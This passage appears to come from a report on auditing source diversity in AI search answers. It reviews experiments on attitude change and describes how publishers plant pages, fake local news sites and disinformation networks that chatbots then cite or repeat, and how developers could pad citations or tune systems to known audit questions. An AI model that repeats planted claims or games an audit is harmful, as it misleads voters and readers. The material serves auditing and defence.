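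Counting the links on these pages would have made them look balanced, yet the one-sided text still changed what people thought. An auditor who wants a score to predict beliefs should therefore score the answer's text separately from its sources. Summaries at the top of the page also changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle. The evidence for effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported is less consistent. Compared with no summary, summaries about harms significantly changed both, while summaries about benefits did not. However, the difference between the two kinds of summary could be due to chance.

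People can also end up with different opinions after searching the same documents. In the first of Sharma and colleagues' two experiments, 115 people researched a disputed topic with an ordinary search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that cited its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents. For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured it.

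| | Ordinary search | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards the person's own view | 1.5 points | 15.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Lean of essays towards the person's own view | 35.4 points | 34.8 points | 34.8 points |
| Extra agreement with an article on the person's own side (5-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary search, and citing sources made no difference. Afterwards, they also showed a stronger preference for a new article that agreed with them over one that disagreed. But their stated attitudes changed no more than those of search users, and their essays were no more one-sided. So the experiment gives mixed evidence on polarisation and, with about 40 people per group, can't rule out small effects. It does show that a score for the diversity of the available documents can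 miss differences in how people use them. User ratings may miss those differences too, because participants rated all three systems as about equally unbiased. In the second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion led them to ask even more one-sided questions.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a diversity score predicts what readers learn. A direct test would need many answers with different scores, perhaps 40 on each of several topics. Each reader would see one answer at random and then write down the best reasons they could think of on each side. If the score is valid for claims about learning, readers of high-scoring answers should give a wider range of reasons. The number of answers matters as much as the number of readers, because testing 2,000 people on the same two answers would show only how those two differ. Attitude change would be a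 poor outcome to measure because, as *From SERPs to Sound* notes, people with strong views on a debated topic seldom change them.

### How publishers can game a score

Once a score affects money or reputation, publishers and developers have a reason to raise it without giving readers anything better. If a tactic raises one score, an auditor can usually catch it by adding a second measure, though this takes extra resources.

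| Tactic | Score that rises | Measure that exposes it | Main cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing pages to be cited | The publisher's share of citations | Share of the page's claims that independent pages confirm | Checking claims by hand, and doubting genuine exclusives |
| Copying a message across many sites | Number of domains | Effective number adjusted for shared claims | Comparing the claims on every cited page |
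| Posing as local news | Number of news outlets | Number of known owners | Investigating owners, and undercounting honest new papers |
| Padding citations | Sources per answer | Share of the answer's claims that each page supports | A very large number of comparisons |
| Adding a token opponent | Coverage of viewpoints | Share of the answer's claims on each side | Labelling claims as well as pages |
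| Tuning to known questions | Any score on those questions | The same score on secret questions | Writing new questions for every audit |

Many companies sell advice on getting pages into AI answers, called generative engine optimization. According to Tannenbaum, the study that founded the field, by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2024, reported that several changes to a page's content made it more visible in controlled tests. *What Drives AI Citations?* later examined 90 days of answers in two markets and found that, within a website, pages that followed the commonly recommended practices received no more citations than other pages. Comparing pages on the same website is important because a well-known site may both follow the advice and attract citations for other reasons.

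Systems cited pages more when the pages' titles and paragraphs matched the questions people ask, but the systems' own searches explained far more of the variation than any page feature did. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, similarly tested whether having a page that matched the question predicted citations to one organisation's website. This predictor scored 0.64 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These scores may misstate the value of a good match, because Tannenbaum copied the website more than two months after collecting the answers and judged the match only by shared words.

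A model's memory can limit how much any web page influences its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Navigating the Shift* (2026), asked GPT-4o to rank well-known products and services using excerpts from a web search. On average, 16% of the names it ranked appeared in none of the excerpts. A car maker with a perfectly optimised page would still be competing with what the model already associates with Toyota.

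These results are mostly about commercial topics, where many pages compete. Getting a planted page into an answer should be much easier when few other pages address the question. In one stunt, a journalist claimed in a single blog post to be a champion hot-dog eater, and Google's AI search repeated the claim within 24 hours, according to Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*. Presumably no other page covered the topic.

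Local elections offer similar opportunities to game answers. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The answer put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local news site but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten such sites that each promoted one Democrat, within a network of 37 sites identified by a security firm. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 test answers, about half of the total. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, which fits the evidence that a system's own search matters more than how a page is written.

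NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested the problem more widely and published its results in Politico on 25 September 2026. Its analysts collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Of these answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that looked like local news, and only one labeled a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, such a site was the only source named in the text.

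The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. These percentages imply only 24 answers per chatbot, so the margins of error are wide, at roughly 51% to 85% for ChatGPT and 15% to 49% for Grok. ChatGPT probably cited these sites more often than Grok, but the order of the five chatbots in between is uncertain.

NewsGuard built its questions around six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, so 48.2% does not estimate how often voters encounter such sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These figures add up to 48.2%, so it seems that no answer cited sites from both sides. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which could explain the gap without any preference in the models. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a browser extension that shows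 its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. An independent repeat of the audit would therefore be useful, although Huo's separate test is consistent with its results.

An audit that counts outlets would treat the Kalamazoo Beacon as one more local newspaper and credit a system for citing it. A measure of political leaning would probably miss it, because a new site has no rating and too few readers for an audience score. Auditors can sometimes trace a site's owner. The Juneau Independent, a real local paper, identified the political groups behind two such sites in Alaska, but Huo couldn't find out who runs the Beacon. When owners are unknown, the auditor can report a range. If 30 outlets have different known owners and ten have unknown owners, the audit covers between 30 and 40 owners, because the known owners might also run the other ten. Another warning sign, which is easier to check, is that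 all of a site's articles are about one candidate.

Other networks repeat the same stories on many sites. In 2024 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with false stories from a Russian disinformation network of 167 sites posing as local news outlets, and the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in a third of their answers. That rate, too, is higher than a sample of ordinary questions would give, because NewsGuard based the test on the network's own stories. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that, according to NewsGuard, another network, Pravda, floods the web with false claims to influence chatbots rather than people directly.

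Comparing the text of pages catches exact copies but can miss rewrites, which a language model can produce in a minute. Suppose an answer cites eight pages, of which five are rewrites of one press release and three are unrelated to any other page. If the auditor compares wording and scores each pair of rewrites 0.3 for similarity, the order-2 effective number is 4.6. If the auditor compares claims and scores each pair 0.9, the number is 2.5. Comparing only wording therefore nearly doubles the apparent diversity.

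### How developers can game a score

None of the audits described so far has found a developer deliberately manipulating a diversity score, but doing so would be easy because the developer controls every step from the search to the list of links.

The simplest way to inflate a source count is to add links. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and cites four pages that each support five of them. If the developer adds four pages on the general topic that support none of the claims, the source count doubles from 4 to 8. Average support per page falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the effective number weighted by claims stays at 4. Equal Coverage also gets worse, rising from 0 to 0.125. Detecting the padding this way takes a lot of computation in a large audit, because a model has to compare every claim with every passage. For 1,000 answers with 20 claims and eight pages each, and ten passages per page,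 that is 1.6 million comparisons.

A more careful developer would add pages that repeat claims the first four already support. Average support then stays at 25%, and only an effective number adjusted for shared claims will show that the added pages contribute no new claims. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since a second source helps readers check a claim. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* found that the number of pages a system cites can diverge sharply from how much each page contributes, so a long list of citations isn't evidence of bad faith.

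Adding a token opposing source can be enough to raise a score that depends only on whether a viewpoint is present. Suppose an answer about zoos cites five supporting pages and makes 20 claims, all in favour. The developer replaces one page with an opposing one and changes one claim to "critics object to captivity". The coverage measure MRecall rises from 0 to 1, but the distance of the answer's claims from an even split falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. The experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues suggests that such a link would do little to help readers, since balanced links did not stop a one-sided summary from changing attitudes.

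The developer could also give the opponents more space but choose their weakest arguments. Counting claims won't expose this, so the auditor would have to recruit a new panel for each topic, made up of people who hold the view, and ask them whether the answer represents it fairly. A developer who reacts by giving every question two equal sides will create false balance, which the auditor can detect by including some settled factual questions in the test.

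Tuning to a known question set is the hardest tactic to detect from a single answer, because the answers to those questions may be good. To detect it, the auditor can write 400 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If a later version of the system covers both sides in 80% of answers to the public questions but 65% of answers to the secret ones, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 24. Without a random split, the gap might exist because the secret questions were harder.

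The auditor should treat each secret question as public after one use, because the company being audited receives every question sent to its product and could record it. Outsiders also can't check the wording of a secret question until the auditor publishes it. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a small public set each year to measure change, write a new secret set for comparing systems, and publish the secret set with the results.
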